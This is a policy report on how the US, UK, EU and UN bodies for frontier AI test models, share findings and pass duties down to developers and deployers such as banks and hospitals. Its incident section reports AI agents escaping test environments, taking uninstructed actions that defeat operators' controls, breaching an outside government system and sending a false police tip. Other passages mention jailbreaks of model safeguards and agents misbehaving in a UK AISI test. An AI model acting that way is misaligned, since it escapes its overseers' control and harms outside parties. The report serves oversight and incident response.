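Safety practices are harder to judge from outside. The Commission has not published the companies' answers, and it would have good reason to keep their security details secret. It could still say how many companies changed their practices after its questions, and roughly how. So far the public knows that OpenAI and Anthropic answered the first round, and that the office had more questions after reading their answers.

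## How the four bodies work together, overlap and conflict

In autumn 2026, the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic while UK AISI was testing the latest frontier models and CAISI had testing agreements with both companies. No shared law connects the three bodies, which cooperate through memoranda and a network of institutes that governments began to set up in 2024.

### The American and British institutes

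CAISI and UK AISI have the closest link. On 1 April 2024, when both were still AI safety institutes, their governments signed a memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists what the institutes "intend" to do, and the table compares the main intentions with the public record.

| Intention in April 2024 | What followed in public |
|---|---|
| Test at least one publicly accessible model together | Joint tests of two unreleased models in 2024, and of the publicly accessible Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
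| Develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the infrastructure | The American institute used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, in 2024 |
| Explore staff exchanges | No later post on UK AISI's blog list mentions one |
| Share information, within the limits of law and contracts | Joint reports; the rest is not public |
| Work with other governments on standards for safety testing | An international network of institutes, founded in November 2024 |

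UK AISI announced at the time that the two institutes would also share access to models. The government's summary of the memorandum doesn't mention this. An institute could hardly promise this access on its own, since the developer normally decides who may use an unreleased model.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Each institute ran its own tasks in what they called joint tests, but they worked together on the methods and on what the results meant.

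The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff first ran the model on a set of practice tasks, looked for technical faults and adjusted their instructions and software. They then ran the full set of tasks, fixed more faults and ran it again. The early version of o1 often had trouble using software tools, so a less careful tester could have mistaken a formatting error for a lack of ability.

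In the American hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. The institute counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten, although a real attacker can also try again.

The results below come from the technical report and two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are the scores of the best model the institutes ran for comparison.

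| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The American and British institutes ranked Claude differently against other models in hacking tests. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, but did better than the other models on the British tasks. Differences this small may be due to chance.

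The improvement in o1's hacking is more convincing because o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model had solved. However, it solved only four more challenges than the best comparison model, and the margin of error on its 45% score is about eight percentage points either way.

Scores from different months are hard to compare even when the same institute produced them. In the Claude test, no model that the British institute ran scored above 36% at apprentice level. A month later, in the o1 test, the best comparison model scored 46% on what appears to be the same 47 tasks, although every comparison model had also been in the Claude test. The institute had probably changed how it ran the models. NIST's summary also gives o1's own score as 36%, while the technical report gives 46%. Someone may have copied the 36% from the Claude page.

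Both institutes easily got around Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, but they reported no safeguard test for o1. Only the American institute published findings on biology. Claude usually did much worse than human experts on research questions, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it access to biological software.

The institutes had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the models. They warned against reading the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe or ready for release. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the findings.

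### From American models to a Chinese one

After these tests, the two institutes did much of their work on American models in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each institute had its own agreement with the company and tested several versions of the filters Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks.

Their next prominent joint report covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights. This time the institutes presented a single set of results under both names.

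Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20 of them. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

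The institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the network had no defenders. Still, they gave other governments a useful warning four days before the model was due to become available for download. The institutes published no comparable joint report on an American model that summer.

In September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint. Officials wanted to secure US systems first, which is reasonable if a model can find flaws in them. But the request makes British access depend on an American timetable, whereas in 2024 the US and UK institutes both tested the same models before release. By October, UK AISI was again working with the US government on testing new models, according to The Indian Express.

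### The International Network

The wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began with a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written around the time of the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco, noted that Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. At that point the members had not yet settled the Network's priorities and structure.

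In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become the network's coordinator.

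The European Commission represents the EU in the Network. A photograph published by the Australian government shows Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, among the representatives at the Vancouver meeting. The Network gives her office no authority over the other members and doesn't commit them to help it enforce the AI Act. It does let European regulators meet people who have tested far more frontier models than they have.

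The AI Office has few experienced testers, so it would benefit from closer ties to UK AISI in particular. UK AISI's blog lists partnerships with the United States, Canada, Australia and a French research institute, and a joint statement with Germany, but no separate agreement with the AI Office.

#### Testing together

The Network's joint exercises compare ways of testing. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third, a July 2025 exercise on AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the EU took part. The agents' tasks concerned fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

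Such exercises can show why two competent teams get different scores from the same model, as the British and American institutes may have done in 2024. The exercises are meant to improve tests, so they are a poor guide to which company has the safest model.

#### Consensus and open questions

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five examples of open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should:

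- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- match the set-up to the purpose, for instance a model's best possible performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and use realistic conditions;
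- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but having it in writing is useful when a company reports a single impressive score without explaining how it produced that score.

Members had not settled the harder questions of whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what to test first when money is short, and how flexible report templates should be. They also had no agreed way to test a complete AI system, with its tools and permissions, rather than just the model inside it, and did not know how much to disclose about a dangerous test.

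Some members have since proposed answers, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends starting with whatever result would change a decision. Singapore's institute wants testers to build realistic environments for whole systems. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker. These are national papers, so other members need not follow them.

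The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers without a person judging each one. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The members plan to write guidance on agents next, but it will come too late to help with the summer's incidents.

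The two leading members describe this work differently. The British talk mainly about trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests. None of the eight points looks especially American, though NIST notes that many reflect CAISI's work.

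### Britain's agreements with other countries

Britain has also made agreements with other countries that depend on foreign models. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos had made other governments keen to learn from it.

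One such link is the agreement with Australia, signed on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will exchange information on frontier capabilities, share research findings and work on evaluation methods. ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) adds that the agreement "opens the door" to staff exchanges.

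Under their agreement, Australia gets early knowledge from Britain's larger institute, and Britain gets another partner for research and tests. But the announcement did not promise joint tests or access to any model. Neither country is home to the leading developers, so neither could offer the other much access. The agreement is recent, and its success will depend on whether the institutes produce joint work.

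Britain and Canada went further when they renewed their 2024 partnership in October. The UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes a plan to explore coordinated evaluations. The full text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, also mentions sending sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That could be useful for secret findings, but it would leave out the AI Office and the UN Panel.

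### The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN Panel has no testing partnership with the other three bodies. It most closely resembles the International AI Safety Report, and people easily confuse the two because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
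| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | More than 100 contributing experts, led by Bengio | 40 appointed members |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers | Vote on the members |
| Secretariat | UK AISI coordinated the 2024 interim report | UN staff |
| Main readers | Governments that need a common account of the technical evidence | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |

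The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had one representative nominated by each of 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report's experts had full control over its content. Stephen Clare, the report's lead writer, told China Daily that the original idea was "to build a shared evidence base to inform decision-making".

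The UN Panel has nearly the same aim as the Safety Report but covers more subjects and answers to more countries. The Panel cites the Safety Report as a source, so a finding that appears in both has less independent support than it seems to, especially if Bengio strongly influenced both. The United States votes against the Panel but works with UK AISI, which coordinated the first edition of the Safety Report, so a government that distrusts the UN can still consult that report.

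The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can use any test results the institutes publish, but it has no right to results they share only with developers and officials. It is unclear how much the Panel relies on the published results. Its case study on Mythos's cyber abilities drew largely on Anthropic and Mozilla, although UK AISI had published its own evaluation of the model in April. The Panel also calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic", which suggests it does not yet see them as a dependable source of evidence.

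### Three bodies, one model

A developer that plans to sell a powerful model in all three markets may face three sets of questions about the same dangers.

| Risk | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests models | Tests models | Supervises the company's assessment and can test the model itself |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests models | Tests models | Same |
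| Loss of control | Not named in its six functions | Tests models | Same |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named in its six functions | Studies persuasion | Same |

An American company may also face a classified review led by the NSA.

Some of this duplication is useful, because a second team with different tasks can catch what the first one missed or show that an alarming score was a fluke. In 2024, for example, a company that had seen only the American hacking results would have thought the upgrade to Claude made no difference.

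The extra work falls mainly on the developer, whose engineers must set up access, explain the model and answer similar questions several times. Each additional copy of the model or connection to it also gives thieves another way to reach the weights. A large company can manage this. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both institutes, and the British partnership also includes research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. A smaller developer might have to choose between voluntary tests, and would then presumably give the AI Office priority, because refusing it can lead to a fine.

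### What the bodies can share

Methods are the easiest thing to share, except for dangerous material such as questions about making a pathogen. Anyone can use Inspect, and non-profit organisations around the world have adopted UK AISI's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Sharing results is harder. The 2024 memorandum made information-sharing subject to national law and contracts, and a developer may have shown an institute its unreleased model on condition that the institute keeps it confidential. Sharing with the AI Office is particularly awkward because the office can fine companies, and a company would be less frank with UK AISI if the institute's report might reach the office.

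American secrecy rules also limit what CAISI can share with the other bodies. It can give the UK AI Security Institute an unclassified score if its agreement with the developer allows. But it could not simply send the classified NSA threshold to the EU AI Office, which might therefore learn that a model had been through an American review without learning what the reviewers considered dangerous.

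Access to a model is the hardest thing to share. An institute cannot normally share its access with another body, and a government may object even when the developer agrees. Kelly reports that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so close relations with CAISI would not have given UK AISI's staff access to it.

### Can one body's test satisfy another's rule?

The AI Office has no general system for accepting a test by CAISI or UK AISI as proof of compliance. Under the AI Act the provider is responsible for evaluating its model and reducing the risks, whoever else has tested it.

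A company could still include a UK AISI result in its model report to the AI Office. If the test used up-to-date methods, the result would be good evidence on a risk such as hacking, and might help the company meet the Code's call for independent evaluators. The result would not cover the company's security, its monitoring after release or its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tested version may also differ from the released one, as it did with o1.

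Neither Britain nor the United States has a general testing rule that a European evaluation could satisfy. An American official could read the European findings and still ask for the model. The US government's September request suggests that it wants to do its own review first, whatever its allies have found.

Mutual recognition would need common standards, which are only beginning to appear. Britain and Canada say they want interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices. But these two countries agree on most things, and practices are easier to recognise than another country's judgement that a model is safe enough. The Network's guidance might eventually help the AI Office decide whether a company's tests are adequate, in which case methods that CAISI helped to develop would support European enforcement.

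### Washington and Brussels

That would be odd, because CAISI's functions, as NIST lists them, still include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and most of the leading developers the AI Office supervises are American.

The first American objection to the EU's rules is that American firms pay most of the cost, because the EU has few leading AI companies of its own. European politicians therefore hear few complaints from their own voters. Safeguards required in Europe can also change a product everywhere, since a company may prefer to maintain one version. And the Commission can demand access to weights and source code, which are among an American company's most valuable secrets, so a leak from Brussels would harm the United States as well as the company.

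Europeans can answer that a country normally sets the rules for products sold on its territory. American car-safety rules, for example, apply to imported German cars. The AI Act covers the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI, and a company that will not accept the duties can keep its model out of the EU. The autumn's inquiries also strengthened the case for questions that companies must answer, since the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough.

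The Americans have a good argument against particular powers, such as emergency measures without a guaranteed hearing. Their objection in principle is weaker, because the US government also decides who abroad may use American models. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A European hospital or bank can lose access to a model through an American decision in which it has no say, and CAISI's voluntary tests do not protect it if the model is dangerous.

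*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* takes a calmer view. It presents European regulation and American policy as different tools and finds growing agreement that today's tests fall short. This fits the Network, where CAISI and the AI Office can agree on how to measure a model while their governments disagree about what to do with the result. The sharpest threats over European enforcement have come from Trump, who can impose tariffs, rather than from CAISI.

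Britain has tried to mediate between the two. At the UN in September, Burnham presented it as an honest broker and called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The AI Security Institute gives Britain influence but needs access to American models, which weakens Britain's position as a broker.

The conflict would become serious if the EU and the United States gave a developer opposite orders. For example, the AI Office might demand access to a model already on sale in Europe while the US government used export controls to forbid the company from giving foreign officials access. The company could then be fined in Europe for refusing access or break American law by granting it. The Commission might agree to examine the model on the company's own computers, so that the weights stay in the United States, but American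 officials could object to that as well. The company's safest course might be to withdraw the model from Europe before either side forced it to choose.

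## How their work reaches developers and deployers

The work of CAISI, UK AISI, the AI Office and the UN Panel can affect a hospital or bank that uses AI, though it will probably never deal with them. Test findings can lead a developer to fix a product, and buyers can use published results when choosing one. Guidance can become part of a contract or an audit, and anyone can reuse the software the institutes give away. The AI Act also requires model providers to give information to firms that build on their models.

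### Private findings that lead to fixes

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of being told.

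The testers first thought the flaws were harmless because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block any attack. They found a way around those protections only after further analysis, so they would probably have cleared the product if they had rushed the test.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, on the safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 the two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or trained its filters. Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025, on the same day as OpenAI. After government testers found a jailbreak that its filters could not detect, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack.

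The companies wrote these accounts, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it ignored. But both institutes supported the accounts. NIST described "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work, and the AI Security Institute referred its readers to both posts. The fixes were therefore probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how many other findings led to no changes.

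Customers benefit from this route without having to do anything. Everyone who used ChatGPT Agent got the repair. The route works best when testers see a model early, because the developer can then still change the safeguards before launch (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). UK AISI did not get this early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the generally available Claude Fable 5.1.

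### What a buyer can read

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some also name their outside testers. Anthropic lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, on a public page about its voluntary commitments. Buyers can learn from this list who did some of the testing, but not what they found.

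The 2024 joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 was more useful. NIST published an overview of the findings on each subject, which a company would have missed if it read only OpenAI's own safety document.

Government assessments now help buyers mostly with Chinese models. A company considering Kimi K3 because it is cheap can read in the institutes' joint assessment that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a network attack. If the company is also considering a new American model, it may have only the developer's claims to rely on for that model.

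The evaluations also measure different things from what most buyers want to know. A bank wants to know whether an assistant will quote the wrong interest rate, while the institutes test whether the model can break into a network or help with a biological weapon. The results are more relevant to the bank's security staff, who decide how much access to give an AI agent. Buyers rarely explain in public why they chose a model, so it's hard to know how often an evaluation has changed their choice.

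### Guidance in contracts, procurement and audits

A customer can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and the US government is a very large customer. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, on ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If that agency made such an evaluation a condition of purchase, a supplier would have to pass it to win federal business, although no law requires it.

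Private contracts matter most after an AI incident. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, research and civil society discussed how organisations should respond to such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that a model provider, cloud company or reseller may hold the technical records of an incident. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence.

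The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant would have this problem, because it has a contract with the software firm but none with OpenAI. OpenAI's records might show why the assistant invented a diagnosis, but the hospital can see them only if the software firm has secured access to them in its own contract.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to handling computer security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the new version may have one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. The revised guide could reach more companies than anything CAISI publishes about frontier models. An auditor who already checks a bank's emergency plans against the guide, for example, would then have a reason to ask about AI.

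### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. By then, several companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments. The work also carried out part of the AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as calling for AI to become part of established incident response "for both the public and private sectors". Members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the document, according to ExecutiveGov.

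The practices introduce the term "SI control incident". According to the full definition, given in the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator may have set these limits to define the task or to keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

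In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. Suppose a bank's agent pays an invoice it had no authority to pay. If nobody told it to, the bank has had a control incident. If a fraudster hid the instruction in an email, the agencies count the payment as instructed, and the bank would treat it as a cyberattack. The bank may not know which it was until it investigates.

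The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

| Stage | Number of practices | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Limit what agents can reach; bring in outside auditors; start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 2 | Define each agent's limits and watch for breaches; make sure agents can't tamper with the monitoring |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve evidence; shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
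| Recover | 1 | Check that containment works before restarting |
| Report | 3 | Inform the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

The document is mainly for the small group of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, refers particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The document says only that its practices "may also apply" to deployers.

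#### What firms should report

A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and give their incident responders a timeline and transcripts. It must also meet any legal duty to report, for instance to CISA. The agencies ask it to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. The last practice is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

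NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. CAISI's requests are closer to information sharing, and developers are not obliged to tell it anything. But a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

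#### Likely effects and a gap

A practising lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. She thinks the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The document was only weeks old when she wrote, but her prediction is plausible because a lawyer who wants to show that a developer was careless could now cite a government list of precautions.

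Following the list could also create legal trouble, because a company may have promised to delete some of the records an investigator might want, or privacy law may require it to delete them. The contributor advises companies to resolve these conflicts before an incident.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's chief operating officer makes a sharper criticism. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they were not part of the practices' main audience.

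He also shows how slowly these incidents came to light. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim who learns of an incident this late has hardly any time to examine them. He advises companies to keep logs for longer and to write notification terms into every contract with a supplier of agents.

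His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in telling deployers that they are exposed. The criticism is also a little unfair, because the practices do include instructions for developers to contact the victims. But they contain almost no guidance for victims on what to do next. Better contracts would not fully solve the problem either, since an organisation can be attacked by an agent from a developer it has no contract with.

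### Free testing software

UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a way of marking the answers, and the software runs the model on the tasks and records what happened.

In 2024 the American institute chose Inspect for tests of an unreleased model. The institute had its own engineers, so its choice is good evidence that the software is useful. Because Inspect is open source, people could keep using their copies even if ministers closed UK AISI.

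Deployers can use it too. A bank could write 200 questions about its loans, have its staff supply the right answers, and retest its assistant whenever the developer updates the underlying model. The bank would learn more about its own product from this than from any published hacking score. For broader checks, NIST (2026) lists Dioptra, its platform for testing how trustworthy an AI system is.

Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, is free, but a bank still needs staff who know how to use it. If the bank tests its AI assistant on 200 questions, Inspect can show that 12 answers are wrong, but the bank has to decide whether that is good enough for its customers. The bank also can't use UK AISI's most sensitive tasks, because the institute keeps them secret.

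### What the AI Act passes down the supply chain

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a model provider must inform the firms that build AI systems on its model. It has to do so without waiting for them to ask, and it must keep the information up to date. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum:

- what the model is for, what kinds of system a firm can build it into, and which uses the provider allows;
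- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- how to connect it to other software, and what inputs and outputs it can handle;
- where applicable, the type and origin of the data for training and testing, and how the provider selected it.

Test results belong in the separate technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and are not on the list. However, Article 53 also requires the information to give firms a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which would be difficult without mentioning any results. A provider might reply that the details are trade secrets, which the article also protects.

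A firm that thinks it has received too little information about a model can use the AI Office's complaints channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of any of the duties for these models, from missing documentation to a poor assessment of systemic risk. The firm must give its name, explain why it qualifies to complain and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

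Only firms that build AI systems are entitled to this information. In the hospital example, that means the software firm, so the hospital has to ask the firm for whatever it needs.

Deployers such as the hospital have had their own transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini explain that they must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. A deployer that uses AI to read people's emotions or sort them by physical characteristics must inform them. So the hospital might have to label AI-generated public advice about an epidemic, but not a discharge letter to a single patient.

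A chatbot's provider, rather than its deployer, must make sure users know they are talking to AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Many organisations are both provider and deployer, because they build a system and then use it themselves.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning). If fine-tuning made each of them a provider of a general-purpose model, thousands of ordinary businesses would owe the AI Office technical documentation.

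The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set a high threshold for modifications. In principle, a modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses a threshold of a third of the original training compute to identify such a change.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these numbers as if they always applied, which would make the threshold too low for modifiers of very large models.

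A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The rule is easy to apply, but compute is sometimes the wrong measure. A short round of further training can weaken safeguards that a developer spent months building, while using far less than a third of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, so staying below the threshold may not protect a company whose small modification made a model much more dangerous.

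### An American model in a European bank

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU. A European bank fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations to build an assistant that answers customers' questions.

The bank would become a provider of the model only if it used more than a third of the original compute:

(1.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 6 × 10^24 operations

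The bank has used about a 600th of the threshold amount of compute. If the model has 200 billion parameters, as in the earlier example, the rule of thumb for training compute implies that the bank trained it on about 8.3 billion tokens of text, or some 12 million pages. The bank would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Annex XII requires the developer to tell the bank the model's number of parameters but not its training compute, on which the bank's status depends. If the bank can't work out the training compute, it would use the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, and it is far below that as well.

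The developer therefore keeps the duties for the model, and the bank is responsible for the assistant as both its provider and its deployer. PPC Land describes this division of responsibility. The table shows what each body can ask of the two companies.

| Body | The American developer | The European bank |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Access for tests before and after release; news of control incidents (all voluntary) | Comments on draft guidance (voluntary) |
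| UK AISI | Access for tests (voluntary) | Nothing in particular; the bank may use Inspect |
| AI Office | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, documents and access to the model (compulsory) | No duties as a model provider |
| UN Panel | Informal advice from its scientists (voluntary) | Informal advice (voluntary) |
| National authorities in the EU | Little, since the AI Office supervises the model | Compliance of the assistant with the AI Act (compulsory) |

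If the model's hacking ability passes the classified American threshold, the US government can also ask the developer to join the voluntary 30-day review. In Europe, the developer may follow the Code of Practice or show another way that it complies with the Act.

The bank can expect the following documents:

1. The Annex XII information, which the developer must provide by law.
2. The summary of the training content, which the developer must publish for everyone.
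3. A system card, if the developer publishes one. The AI Act does not require it, and it may or may not include findings by CAISI or UK AISI.
4. Whatever the bank has negotiated, such as notice of incidents within a set number of days.

The developer's full technical documentation, assessment of systemic risks and incident reports are meant for the AI Office, and the bank doesn't automatically receive them. The bank also has no right to anything the developer told CAISI or UK AISI in confidence.

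The bank must make sure customers know they are talking to AI. If it later used the model to decide who qualifies for a loan, the Act's rules for high-risk systems would also apply from December 2027.

Suppose the assistant then tells a customer about someone else's overdraft. The national authorities would deal with the bank, because the assistant is the bank's system. If the bank thinks the developer concealed a known limitation, it can complain to the AI Office, which can question the developer. The AI Office could fine the developer for breaking its duties, but the fine would not compensate the bank or its customers.

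### Where the chain breaks

A bank that deploys a model may not know what testers found. The NSA's threshold is classified, and American officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments of models, although some have appeared since. If the NSA examined the model for 30 days, the bank might learn only that the developer released it afterwards. The release would be weak evidence of what the NSA found, because developers don't need its approval to release a model.

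The American review may also leave out the version the bank is using. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks said the review would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not each new version number. This spares developers much delay. But a bank that installs five small updates may end up with a model quite different from the one officials examined, and nobody will have told the bank that the review no longer applies.

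Another problem is that the institutes mostly test models, while customers use finished products. A product includes instructions, filters, data and permissions that the testers never saw, and in this example the bank has also changed the model. According to Ticong, UK AISI itself said that the set-up in which its agents misbehaved in July did not reflect commercial use. A well-designed assistant might be much safer than the model inside it, while a carelessly designed one with access to every customer's account might be more dangerous.

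CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent by testing the whole product. A test of the model's answers alone would probably have missed them. ChatGPT Agent had enough users to justify weeks of expert attention, but no institute could give every bank's assistant that much attention. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies. Banks will have to test their own assistants or pay someone else to do it.

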